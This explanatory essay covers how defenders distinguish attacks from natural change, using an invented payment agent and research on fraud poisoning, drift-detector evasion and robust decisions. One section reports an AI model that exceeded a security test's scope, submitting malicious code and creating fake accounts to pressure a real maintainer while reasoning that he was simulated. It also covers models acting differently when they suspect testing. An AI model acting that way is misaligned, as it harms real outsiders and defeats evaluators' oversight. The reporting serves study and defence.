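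Their defence uses trusted data differently. It takes random genuine payments and changes the details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet address, while leaving the amount and time alone. It labels the results as frauds, keeps those that the current model misses, and retrains the model on them. This almost completely stopped the attack on one of the six systems when the fraudster had limited knowledge. It helped least with a system that combined two models, where losses sometimes rose. The defence also raised the number of false alarms by between 13 and 83 per cent, in systems where about four in five alarms or more were already false because fraud is rare.

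A second defence limits how much any one source can influence the model. Suppose the manufacturer's payment agent learns what a normal invoice looks like from 1,000 invoices, and one of its 400 suppliers sent 600 of them. That supplier has 60 per cent of the influence if every invoice counts equally, but only 0.25 per cent if every supplier does. The limit fails if an attacker can cheaply register many suppliers, and it can't protect a profile that the agent builds from one supplier's invoices alone.

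The bank can also delay its updates. If 90 per cent of defrauded customers complain within 60 days, a model trained only on payments at least 60 days old will have the right labels for most frauds. But it will take two months to begin adapting to a change such as a lockdown. A compromise is to delay only the updates that would make the model more lenient, although it would then be slow to stop flagging honest customers' payments.

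Finally, staff can check a random sample of the payments the model passed, for example by asking the customers about them. If they check 1 per cent, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 missed frauds, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.63. The fraudster cannot lower that chance by making the payments look more normal to the model. The sample would catch only about one in 100 of the missed frauds, so its main use is to reveal that an attack is under way.

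### Anticipating the next disguise

Retraining responds to what offenders did last time. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, instead treats detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can change the features of a case at a cost. The adversary disguises a case only if the gain is worth the cost, and chooses the lowest-cost disguise that works. The classifier calculates in advance which cases would be worth disguising and what they would look like afterwards.

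In an invented example, fraudsters attempt 40 thefts of £600 a day, all at night and all to accounts less than a month old. Customers also make genuine payments to accounts this new, 10 a night and 300 during the day. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank £20. A model trained on past data will block only night payments to new accounts, because that data contains no daytime fraud. This stops every theft and costs the bank £200 a day.

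Waiting until morning costs a fraudster perhaps £5, so the thefts move to the daytime and the bank loses £24,000 a day. Getting an older account costs £700, more than the theft would bring in. A bank that anticipates this will block payments to new accounts at any hour. That costs £6,200 a day in blocked genuine payments, but leaves fraudsters no profitable way to disguise a theft.

Anticipation is not always worth the cost. With only eight thefts a day, leaving the daytime open would cost £5,000 (£4,800 in thefts and £200 in blocked night payments), which is less than £6,200. The simple rule would also be enough if the night-time pattern came from something that would not react, such as a faulty program that sent payments twice. Dalvi and colleagues found that their approach could greatly outperform an ordinary classifier at detecting spam. But their basic game assumes that each side knows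 the other's costs, and a fraudster who had found a supply of older accounts for £400 would defeat the bank's rule.

People also adapt to rules without committing fraud. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) study this in *Strategic Classification*. In their model, an institution announces a rule, and people then change their features to get a better decision, which takes effort or money. The institution looks for the rule that will be most accurate after people respond.

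Suppose the payment agent approves new suppliers that score at least 60 for reliability, and any supplier can add up to 10 points by asking satisfied customers for reviews. A supplier that would otherwise score 52 can now pass. Raising the cut-off to 70 restores the original standard, because only suppliers that would otherwise score at least 60 can reach it. But a supplier that scores 65 without asking for reviews now has to collect them, and will fail if nobody tells it to.

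A supplier who collects reviews to influence the agent is engineering a shift, but isn't committing fraud. Some responses, such as buying a better scale, even make the supplier more reliable.

### Separating adversarial drift from natural drift

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three marks of adversarial drift: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the model in use, and it makes that model perform worse. Drift during the lockdowns lacked the first mark, because genuine purchases changed. But a bank lacks the labels it needs to check which class has changed.

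Their method uses the second mark and needs few labels. It divides the features between two models. One makes the decisions, so an attacker can learn about it by submitting test cases, while the other stays hidden. If a bank's visible model used amounts and times and its hidden model used devices and recipients, a fraudster could learn which amounts pass but would get no feedback about devices. Successful frauds would then get past the visible model more often than the hidden one. When disagreement between the two models rises, the system raises an alarm and obtains labels to check whether its accuracy has fallen.

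Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four data sets, including phishing websites and the mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. Each attacker used 9,000 cases to probe the model before attacking. Without retraining, average accuracy over the whole stream was 69 to 74 per cent. The two-model system detected every attack and averaged 85 to 97 per cent, using labels for at most 5 per cent of cases. A system that immediately received every label averaged 94 to 98 per cent. An ordinary detector for unlabelled data, which monitored cases the model classified with low confidence, missed all four attacks because the attackers avoided such cases.

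The experiment shows that a hidden model can reveal an attack, but not that it can distinguish an attack from natural drift, because the simulated streams contained none. A lockdown that changed what people bought but not which devices they used could also make the two models disagree. The labels collected after the alarm would help identify the cause, since they would show whether genuine cases had changed too.

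Korycki and Krawczyk try to distinguish natural drift from attacks by how each develops over time. They expect natural drift to become more prominent, and an attack to come in bursts and make up a small part of the data. Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal cases and tracks the trend in its errors. It limits the influence of extreme cases and tries to filter out those that look like noise, to keep a burst of false data from changing what it has learned as normal.

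They tested the detector on 12 data streams, either flipping 5 to 25 per cent of the labels at random or inserting 10 to 100 blocks of 250 invented cases. It kept the classifier more accurate than five standard detectors did. With many invented blocks, classifiers that relied on the standard detectors did worse than random guessing. However, neither attack was designed to evade the new detector. If a fraudster slowly increased the share of false cases, the change would match the detector's description of natural drift.

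An attacker who knows how a detector compares old data with new can sometimes hide even a large change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove this for several common designs in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. Suppose a detector compares the last seven days' payments with those of the seven days before. If a fraudster steals £700 every Monday, each seven-day window contains exactly one theft, so the two windows look the same. The thefts must have begun before the monitoring did, because the first one would otherwise make the windows differ. In 500 simulated runs, such a detector missed a pattern that repeated once per window, while one that compared new data with everything since the start found it. Combining detectors helps because an attack must then evade all of them.

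Missing some changes can also be useful. Water companies use pressure readings to find leaks, but the readings also change between weekdays and weekends. Hinder and colleagues found that a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly detected the leak. The window length determines which natural changes the detector ignores, but an attacker who copies the rhythm of those changes may also go undetected.

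### Attackers that learn between updates

Recent experiments in network security let the attacker and the defender take turns learning. Rivas and colleagues trained an attacker to alter malicious packets in ways meant to keep them working, such as changing how long a packet may stay on the network. The defender learned which of four methods to use to update its model. The methods differed in which cases they used and whether they needed new labels.

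On one data set, attacks cut the model's accuracy from about 97 per cent to 64–69 per cent. After the defender adapted, new attacks cut it only to 76–78 per cent. On a second data set, adaptation did not help, and accuracy under attack stayed at 66–70 per cent.

Rivas and colleagues recommend that organisations short of time label a small random sample and retrain on it, since as few as 20 cases could help. But the data set where adaptation worked was about half malicious traffic, so 20 random cases would include about 10 attacks. If one packet in 1,000 were malicious, a sample of 20 would usually contain no attacks.

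In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) trained several attackers and rewarded them for using different methods from one another. The attackers took turns, and the defender retrained after each attack. In a second experiment, each attacker had three turns in a row. The table compares four different attackers with the first three turns of a single attacker.

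| Round | Different attackers: accuracy after attack | After retraining | Same attacker: accuracy after attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| 2 | 35% | 92% | 32% | 91% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 4% | 92% | – | – |

Rivas and Piplai conclude that a variety of attackers defeats a defender that only reacts. But one attacker that kept learning did almost the same damage in three rounds, so variety may matter less than the chance to learn again after each update. The attacks may also be easier than real ones, because some of the attackers' changes might stop a real packet from working. In both experiments, retraining restored accuracy to at least 80 per cent each time, yet in the first three rounds each attack did more damage than the one before. High accuracy after an update showed that the defender had learned the previous attack, but was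 a poor predictor of how well it would handle the next one.

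## When the right response depends on the cause

The payment agent can respond to a notice of new bank details with the same phone call, no matter who wrote it. In other cases, the right response depends on the cause. Some defences that cope well with random damage fail when an opponent does the same amount of damage, and some that stop an opponent are unnecessary work when there isn't one.

### The same damage, placed by chance or by an opponent

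Engineers can calculate how much damage a message can survive. Imagine that the warehouse sends its scale readings to the agent as a string of bits, and 30 per cent of them arrive flipped, with a 0 turned into a 1 or the reverse. If each bit flips independently by chance, the most information that a transmitted bit can carry is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of a flip. When p is 0.3, H(p) is about 0.88, so each transmitted bit can carry about 0.12 bits of the message. The warehouse has to send more than eight bits for every bit of the message, but with a good enough code the agent will almost never misread the message.

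The result is different if an adversary chooses which 30 per cent to flip. *Binary Causal-Adversary Channels* (2009) considers an adversary who sees each bit as it is sent but cannot see later ones. It proves that if the adversary can flip a fraction p of the bits, the rate cannot exceed 1 − 4p, so no code can guarantee a positive rate once p reaches a quarter.

The reason is clearest when the adversary knows the whole string in advance. Any large set of coded messages contains two that differ in at most about half their bits. If the warehouse sends one of them, the adversary can flip half of the bits where they differ, which is at most about a quarter of the string. The received string is then equally close to both messages, so the agent can only guess which one was sent. Random flips would almost never fall in exactly those places.

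The adversary's power therefore depends on what it knows. *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (2014) ranks adversaries from those who see the whole string to those who see none of it. If the warehouse and the agent share a secret, they can use it to shuffle the bits and disguise their values. The adversary's flips then affect the code like random errors, and a rate of 0.12 is possible again. Sharing a secret would not help against ordinary noise.

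A similar gap appears when several computers have to agree. Suppose the manufacturer runs copies of its payment agent on several machines, so that one failure can't block a payment or cause a wrong one. Message delays are unpredictable, so no machine can distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one. If f of the n machines may crash, each machine can wait for replies from only n − f, including itself. Any two groups of that size must share at least one machine, or they could reach opposite decisions, so n must be at least 2f + 1.

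If the f faulty machines may send false messages instead of crashing, one machine in common is not enough, because it could be faulty. The groups need f + 1 machines in common to guarantee that at least one is not faulty, which requires n to be at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one machine that sends false messages therefore takes four machines, while three are enough to tolerate one crash. With only three, the faulty machine could send one of the others a vote to pay and the other a vote to wait, and each would count a majority of two. Fewer machines can be enough if messages always arrive within a known time.

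Both formulas also assume that no more than f machines go wrong. This is reasonable when crashes are independent. If each of three machines is down on 1 per cent of days, two or more will be down on only about 0.03 per cent of days. But if all the machines run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it to take over the rest, and adding a fourth won't help.

The third gap concerns learning from examples. With random label noise, each label is wrong with the same probability. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy as long as this probability is below one half. Given enough examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones for every kind of case.

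Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study an adversary who supplies some of the examples, has unlimited computing power and can see everything the learner has calculated so far. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε on any nontrivial problem once the share of malicious examples reaches ε/(1 + ε), however much data it has. For an error rate of 5 per cent, that share is about 4.8 per cent.

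An example with invoices shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 genuine invoices carry a fuel surcharge, and the agent has to learn whether to accept them. The adversary adds 50 copies of these invoices with the opposite label. The agent now sees each label equally often on surcharge invoices, and if it guesses wrong it will misjudge 5 per cent of genuine invoices. The adversary's copies make up 4.8 per cent of the 1,050 examples. Random errors at that rate would have mislabelled only two or three of the 50 genuine surcharge invoices.

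These limits apply to what a defender can guarantee, and real attackers are often weaker than the theory assumes. A fraudster who cannot see the agent's calculations may not know to imitate invoices with fuel surcharges. But a defender who has measured only how well a system copes with random errors does not know how well it will cope with errors an attacker chooses.

European law also treats faults and attacks separately. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its fourth paragraph covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and its fifth covers adversarial and poisoning attacks, according to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024). *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes a draft of the paragraph on faults, which suggests redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. Backups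 work well against faults but poorly against an attack that works equally well on the backup. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also discusses adversarial and non-adversarial robustness separately.

### Where to put limited protection

The cause also affects where a defender should spend a limited budget. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares sites that face random hazards with sites that face an opponent. The best policy against random hazards is to concentrate on the sites where protection has the most effect, whereas the best policy against an opponent is to spread protection to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

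Suppose an agent has one unit of protection to divide between two warehouses, the first with stock worth £10 million and the second with stock worth £6 million. A full unit prevents all damage at a warehouse, half a unit prevents half, and so on. One of the two will be hit. If each is equally likely to be hit by chance, putting the whole unit in the first warehouse leaves an average loss of £3 million, because the unprotected second warehouse is hit half the time. But an opponent will always choose the second warehouse, and the loss is £6 million.

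If the first warehouse gets 0.625 of the unit and the second gets 0.375, a hit on either would cost £3.75 million. The opponent gains nothing by choosing between them, so the average loss is the same whether the cause is chance or an opponent.

Let q be the probability that the threat is an opponent. Protecting only the first warehouse costs an average of £(3 + 3q) million, while the split always costs £3.75 million, so the split is better when q is above 25 per cent. No compromise between the two does better than both, because the expected loss changes in a straight line from one to the other. A manufacturer that puts q between 40 and 80 per cent can choose the split without refining its estimate. Near the threshold, the wrong choice adds little to the average cost. If q is really 30 per cent, protecting only the first warehouse costs an average of £3.9 million, which is £150,000 more than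 the split.

With two warehouses and one unit, the best split against an opponent happens to be proportional to the value of the stock. Golany and colleagues show that this common rule of splitting by value is not optimal in general. If there were a third warehouse with £4 million of stock, a proportional split would let an opponent destroy £5 million of stock at the first. Giving the three warehouses about 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03 of the unit would cut the most an opponent could destroy to £3.9 million.

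Some protection, such as a single guard, cannot be divided. An opponent who can see where the guard is will strike the other warehouse and destroy at least £6 million of stock. The manufacturer can instead choose the guard's post at random each night, with a probability of 0.625 for the first warehouse, and keep the choice secret. The expected loss is then £3.75 million wherever the opponent strikes, so secrecy saves at least £2.25 million. Secrecy does not help against a fire, and the guard should then stay at the first warehouse.

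An opponent can also change how hard it tries. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who sees the defence and then chooses how hard to try, weighing the value of success against the effort. A stronger defence may lead the attacker to try harder, to make up for a lower chance of success, or to try less, because the attack is no longer worth the effort.

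A simple case shows both effects. Suppose an attacker spends a and a defender spends d, both in thousands of pounds, and the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d). If success is worth £16,000 to the attacker, the attacker profits most by spending √(16d) − d, or nothing when that is negative. The last column of the table shows the results if the attacker's spending stayed at £3,000 whatever the defender spent, as the force of a natural hazard would.

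| Defender spends | Attacker spends | Chance of success | Chance if the attacker did not react |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £3,000 | 75% | 75% |
| £4,000 | £4,000 | 50% | 43% |
| £9,000 | £3,000 | 25% | 25% |
| £16,000 | £0 | 0% | 16% |

A defender who ignored the attacker's reaction would overvalue the first increase in spending and undervalue the last. The last increase is so effective because it makes the attacker give up, whereas no amount of protection makes a storm less likely. Because deterrence depends on the attacker knowing about the defence, the manufacturer may want to advertise how strong its protection is while keeping tonight's arrangements secret.

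Zhuang and Bier intend the model to give general insights, because its inputs are often hard to estimate. They also assume that attacker and defender know each other's values and costs. A fraudster who believes that the manufacturer spends £4,000 on defence will attack even if it spends £16,000.

### Responses for an opponent, for nature and for both

Attackers can be open to influence in ways that natural hazards are not. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* points out that a defender can inform, deceive, deter or distract terrorists, but not a hurricane. The table compares eight responses that the payment agent or its owner might consider.

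| Response | If an opponent caused the change | If chance caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose invoices for full checks at random | The opponent cannot plan around the checks | Checks miss the invoices most likely to contain errors |
| Conceal the rules for flagging invoices | The opponent has to guess what will pass | No benefit, and honest suppliers cannot avoid mistakes |
| Announce that staff phone about every new account | Some forgers give up | No effect |
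| Preserve emails and access records | The bank and police can trace the opponent | Limited benefit in finding the fault |
| Retrain on recent cases | The agent may learn what the opponent wants it to learn | Accuracy recovers |
| Delay the payment | Allows time to check | Allows time to check |
| Confirm by a separate route | Exposes a forgery | Exposes a mistake |
| Pay only accounts already on file | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

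The first four responses are mainly useful against an opponent. Retraining suits natural changes, but it is dangerous against a fraudster who can supply the training cases. The last three work against either cause, but they make honest suppliers wait longer for their money, and a supplier that really has closed its old account cannot be paid until someone checks.

Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, study a defender who can invest in protection against nature, terrorism or both at once. How sure the defender should be of the cause before specialising depends on how much less effective the general response is. Suppose a specialised response prevents 90 per cent of the harm from its own cause and none from the other, while a general response costs the same and prevents 60 per cent of the harm from either. If both causes would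 do equal harm, the specialised response is better only when the defender is more than two-thirds sure of the cause, since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

If the general response prevented 85 per cent, the defender would need to be more than 94 per cent sure of the cause before specialising. If it prevented 45 per cent or less, the defender should always choose the specialised response that suits the more likely cause. So working out the cause is most valuable when the general response is weak.

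Some responses also interfere with each other. The manufacturer should repair the warehouse scale immediately if it reads light because a part has worn out, but if someone tampered with it, an immediate repair may destroy evidence of how they did it. A warehouse with a spare scale can avoid this choice by weighing deliveries on the spare and setting the suspect one aside for examination.

A safe fallback requires deciding what the system can do without. Barbeau and colleagues distinguish critical functions, such as cooling a nuclear reactor, from secondary ones, such as the printing service for the plant's employees. During a disruption, operators can give up secondary functions to protect critical ones. The payment agent could likewise stop accepting changes of account for a day while still paying wages. Its owner can list its secondary functions in advance, without knowing what will cause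 a disruption.

### Identifying the opponent, then adapting

When a specialised response is much better than a general one, an agent can try to identify its opponent during the encounter and adapt its behaviour, as the radio did with its jammer. *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023) tested this in a simulated game between a kicker and a goalkeeper. Earlier researchers had trained adversarial goalkeepers that often won without playing properly. For example, they might contort themselves on the ground, a strange sight that disrupted the kicker's neural network.

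The kicker can defend itself by ignoring the goalkeeper's movements, storing the goalkeeper's first position and using it in place of the current one. The kicker then no longer sees the strange behavior. This would put it at a disadvantage against an ordinary goalkeeper, whose movements it needs to follow, so the right response depends on which kind of goalkeeper it faces.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish adversarial goalkeepers from ordinary ones. The best classifier that used single moments was about 71 per cent accurate. A network that processed a whole episode as a sequence reached about 98 per cent. For use during play, they averaged the network's last 35 outputs, where 0 meant adversarial and 1 meant ordinary. An average below 0.05 counted as adversarial, one above 0.8 as ordinary, and anything between as unsure. The kicker thus needed stronger evidence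 to call a goalkeeper adversarial than to call it ordinary.

The live classifier, using the kicker's observations as input, correctly identified 90 per cent of adversarial goalkeepers and 98 per cent of ordinary ones. It gave no confident label to the rest and never mistook one kind for the other. When the kicker ignored the movements of goalkeepers that the classifier labelled adversarial, its average win rate against them rose from 55 to 72 per cent.

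A second version classified the activity inside the kicker's own network. It raised the win rate by about as much, but labelled 2.6 per cent of ordinary goalkeepers as adversarial. If one goalkeeper in 100 were adversarial, about three quarters of this version's alarms would be false, so the kicker would often stop watching an opponent it needed to watch.

The goalkeepers in the experiment had learned to beat the kicker but not to avoid detection by the classifier. Caulfield Curley and colleagues suggest penalising an adversarial goalkeeper in training whenever the classifier recognises it. Such a goalkeeper might have to behave more normally and so do less damage, but the researchers did not test this.

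### Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose

An agent that changes its behaviour when it detects an attack gives an opponent a new way to influence it. Suppose a kicker stops watching a goalkeeper that behaves oddly. A goalkeeper that knew this could writhe on the ground until the kicker stopped watching, then get up and block the shot. The kicker's classifier would have correctly detected the odd behaviour, but the response would still have helped the goalkeeper.

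The payment agent would have the same weakness if it froze all payments to a supplier for three days after every forged notice. Suppose each freeze costs the manufacturer £2,000 in late deliveries. Someone who sends one crude forgery a week can cost the manufacturer £104,000 a year, about twice the £50,000 that a successful fraud would cost. The sender doesn't need to deceive the agent, and the plan works best if every forgery is easy to recognise. If the agent responds with a £20 phone call instead, the same 52 emails cost £1,040.

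The owner can address this problem by limiting what an alarm triggers. A better detector would not solve it, because the alarms are correct. Refusing the new account number stops the fraud, while payments to the account on file can continue once a call has confirmed it. More disruptive responses should require evidence that an outsider cannot easily produce, such as a record that someone has broken into the manufacturer's own system. If an agent has to stop work after an alarm, its owner should know how often an outsider could force a stop and how much harm each one would do.

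An attacker may also want the agent to use its fallback. Barbeau and colleagues mention attacks on navigation systems that force communications from an encrypted mode into plain text. The system responds to an apparent fault by switching to a simpler mode, which is easier to attack. Similarly, if a payment agent accepted instructions by text message whenever its email system failed, an attacker would have a reason to make the email system fail. A fallback is safe against an attacker only if the agent can do no more harm in that mode than in its normal one, even when the attacker has forced the switch.

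### When the scene is a test

To find out how an agent behaves, testers also engineer what it encounters, as adversaries and helpers do. For example, a manufacturer might send its own payment agent a forged notice to see whether it phones the supplier. An agent that notices something artificial about a scene may therefore be right that someone designed it but wrong to treat that person as an enemy. It may also wrongly conclude that nothing in the scene is real, which can do far more harm.

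In July 2026, this mistake became a practical concern at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI was testing the hacking skills of AI models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had deliberately been given internet access, with some safety filters switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

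The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether it had good reason to do so. They recreated the situation in a simulation, asked the model whether the maintainer was real, and checked its answers for 15 kinds of invalid argument.

About 90 per cent of the answers cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for the account number ending in 777. About a fifth cited how well the project matched the theme of the exercise, although the model had found the project by searching for that theme. About a third argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the intended solution.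 Järviniemi and colleagues report that every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours arguments for the conclusion that lets it continue the task.

Better information did not stop the attacks. The team added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, including statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. A mistaken belief about the situation therefore cannot fully explain the model's behavior.

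Even without motivated reasoning, a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained access to outsiders' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models expressed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal deployment traffic.

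That rate is low, but real tasks may be much more common than tests. Suppose one task in 100 is a test and the model recognises half of the tests. In 10,000 tasks, it would correctly suspect 50 tests and wrongly suspect about 75 real tasks, so only 40 per cent of its suspicions would be right.

Treating a real person as simulated is also much worse than treating a simulated person as real, because the first mistake may do serious harm, while the second may only make the agent fail an exercise. If the harm is 100 times as large as the value of completing the exercise, the agent would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the person was simulated before the action was worth taking. In AISI's tests, the attack would not have been justified even if the agent had been certain, because the instructions did not allow it against anyone outside the exercise.

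An authorised exercise can permit conduct that would be wrong elsewhere. For example, an agent may break into a practice network if the network's owner built it for that purpose and named it as the target. The permission comes from the owner's instructions and covers only the named target, even if the agent guesses that another system is also a simulation. AISI similarly concludes that testers must use environments that prevent harm however the models behave.

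A suspicion of being tested can also make an agent behave better, which makes test results harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. The improvement may come from better training, from recognising the test, or from both.

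Bad behaviour is hard to interpret too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent. It might have acted differently if it had believed that the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, because models also say that results are fabricated when the targets are real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is less informative, because the tester can't tell whether it would continue after the test. The agent that faced a patient adversary had the same problem, since the adversary behaved like an indifferent bandit for as long as the test lasted.

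## Preparing for the worst case without deciding the cause

An agent facing a patient adversary may never find out, but it can still choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Engineers call this approach robust control, and they often find the best action by imagining an opponent who picks the most harmful disturbance. They don't have to believe this opponent exists, and the resulting action offers the same protection whether the real disturbance comes from a saboteur or from the weather.

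### Games against nature

The statistician Abraham Wald brought the imagined opponent into statistics in the 1940s. He treated a decision as a game in which the statistician picks a rule for acting on the data and nature picks the true state of the world. Under his minimax rule, the statistician chooses the option with the smallest maximum loss. Wald argued that statisticians who know nothing about nature's choice might reasonably act as if nature wanted to cause losses, though he did not think it did.

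Suppose the payment agent also decides how to buy next quarter's steel. It can sign a fixed-price contract, buy at the market price, or buy half each way. The table shows invented profits in thousands of pounds. The agent has no idea how likely each price change is.

| Option | Price falls | Price steady | Price rises | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
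| Market price | 120 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Half of each | 85 | 55 | 25 | 55 | 35 |

Under Wald's rule, the agent chooses the fixed price, which earns £50,000 whatever happens. Under the Laplace rule, it treats the three cases as equally likely and chooses the market price, which has the highest average. Leonard Savage's rule uses regret, which is the gap between what an option earns and the most the agent could have earned in that case. The agent chooses half of each because that makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend Savage's rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

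In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule than Wald's for situations where the evidence is too sparse to assign probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that the rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. Here the market price scores higher if the best case gets more than about 42 per cent of the weight, and the fixed price scores higher if it gets less.

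*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares such rules by the axioms they satisfy. Each rule has a weakness. The Laplace rule's result depends on how the agent divides up the cases. Suppose the agent counts a price rise due to ordinary demand separately from one due to traders who anticipate its orders. There are now four cases, the average for the market price drops from 60 to 45, and the rule favors the fixed price. The decision changed only because the agent distinguished chance from an opponent, although both kinds of rise would cost it the same.

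An agent using Savage's rule can change its choice when it gets an extra option that it does not take. Suppose a broker offers a bet on falling prices that would earn £190,000 if the price fell and £20,000 if it held steady, but lose £60,000 if it rose. The agent would reject the bet, but the possible regret of missing it would make the agent switch from buying half at the fixed price and half at the market price to buying everything at the market price. Wald's rule depends only on each option's worst case, so if the fixed-price supplier offered a free £10,000 rebate whenever the market price fell, the contract would rank no higher than before.

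Gustafsson (2022) proves in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that no rule can avoid all three of these weaknesses if it also ranks options consistently and treats two cases alike when neither is more probable. The minimax rule is therefore one defensible choice among several. Its advantage is a guarantee, which is valuable when a single bad result could ruin the agent's owner.

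### Limiting what a disturbance can do

H-infinity control, which engineers developed in the 1980s, applies the idea of a guarantee to machines. It requires that, for every possible disturbance,

error energy ≤ γ² × disturbance energy

Energy here means the sum of the squares over time, and the engineer tries to make γ² as small as possible.

Suppose the agent controls the heating in a paint shop. In minute t, the temperature is x_t degrees from its target, the heater applies a correction u_t, and a draught or some other outside influence adds a push w_t:

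x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t

Large corrections are expensive, so the engineer counts them as part of the error. If the shop starts at its target temperature, the requirement is

Σ(x_t² + u_t²) ≤ γ² Σw_t²

The controller can correct the whole error every minute. A push of 1 degree then causes an error of 1 degree, followed by a correction of 1 degree, and has no further effect. The squared error and squared correction add up to 1² + 1² = 2 for each unit of disturbance energy, whatever the pattern of pushes, so γ² is 2. No controller that can respond to a push only after it shows up in the temperature can guarantee a lower figure.

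If the pushes are random and independent, a gentler controller has a lower average penalty. The best one corrects about 62 per cent of the error each minute, and its average penalty is 1.62. It does worse under a steady push. If a draught removes 1 degree every minute, the shop stays 1.62 degrees too cold, because 62 per cent of 1.62 is 1, so the controller only replaces the heat lost. The penalty is then 1.62² for the error plus 1² for the correction, or about 3.62.

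| Share of the error corrected each minute | Average cost of random pushes | Cost of the worst pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 80% | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The same requirement can be stated as a game in which an imagined opponent picks the pushes and scores the error energy minus γ² times the energy it uses. The guarantee holds if the controller can always keep that score from rising above zero. The opponent's best strategy against the gentle controller is a steady push in one direction. A door left open in winter would produce the same kind of push, so preparing for an enemy here also prepares the shop for an ordinary accident.

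The guarantee depends on the equation being right. It does not cover someone who unplugs the heater.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent knows the probability of each transition. In a robust one, it knows only a set P(s, a) of possible distributions for each state s and action a. It then solves the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [r(s, a) + δ Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

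Here V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) is the reward, s′ is the next state, and δ is the discount factor. The only change from the usual equation is the minimum, which means the value is calculated under the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose the payment agent can't pay an invoice until it has spoken to the supplier. It can phone once a day, which costs £30 a day in staff time and late fees, or pay a courier £65 to settle the matter at once. The chance that the supplier answers on any day is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. If the agent knew it was 50 per cent, it would phone, because the calls would cost an average of £30/0.5, or £60. A robust agent assumes the worst case, 40 per cent, so it expects phoning to cost £75 and sends the courier.

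The supplier may be short of staff, or someone may be blocking its phone line. A staff shortage might permanently lower the chance of an answer, while an attacker could change that chance every day. The agent doesn't need to know which it is facing, because it is in the same position every morning and an attacker would therefore choose 40 per cent each time.

This result holds more generally when the agent discounts future rewards, has no deadline, and faces a rectangular set of possibilities. A set is rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently. The same policy is then best against a nature that chooses once and one that chooses at every step. With a deadline, the two cases can differ, because the agent may behave differently as the deadline approaches and only a nature that chooses at every step can adjust to that.

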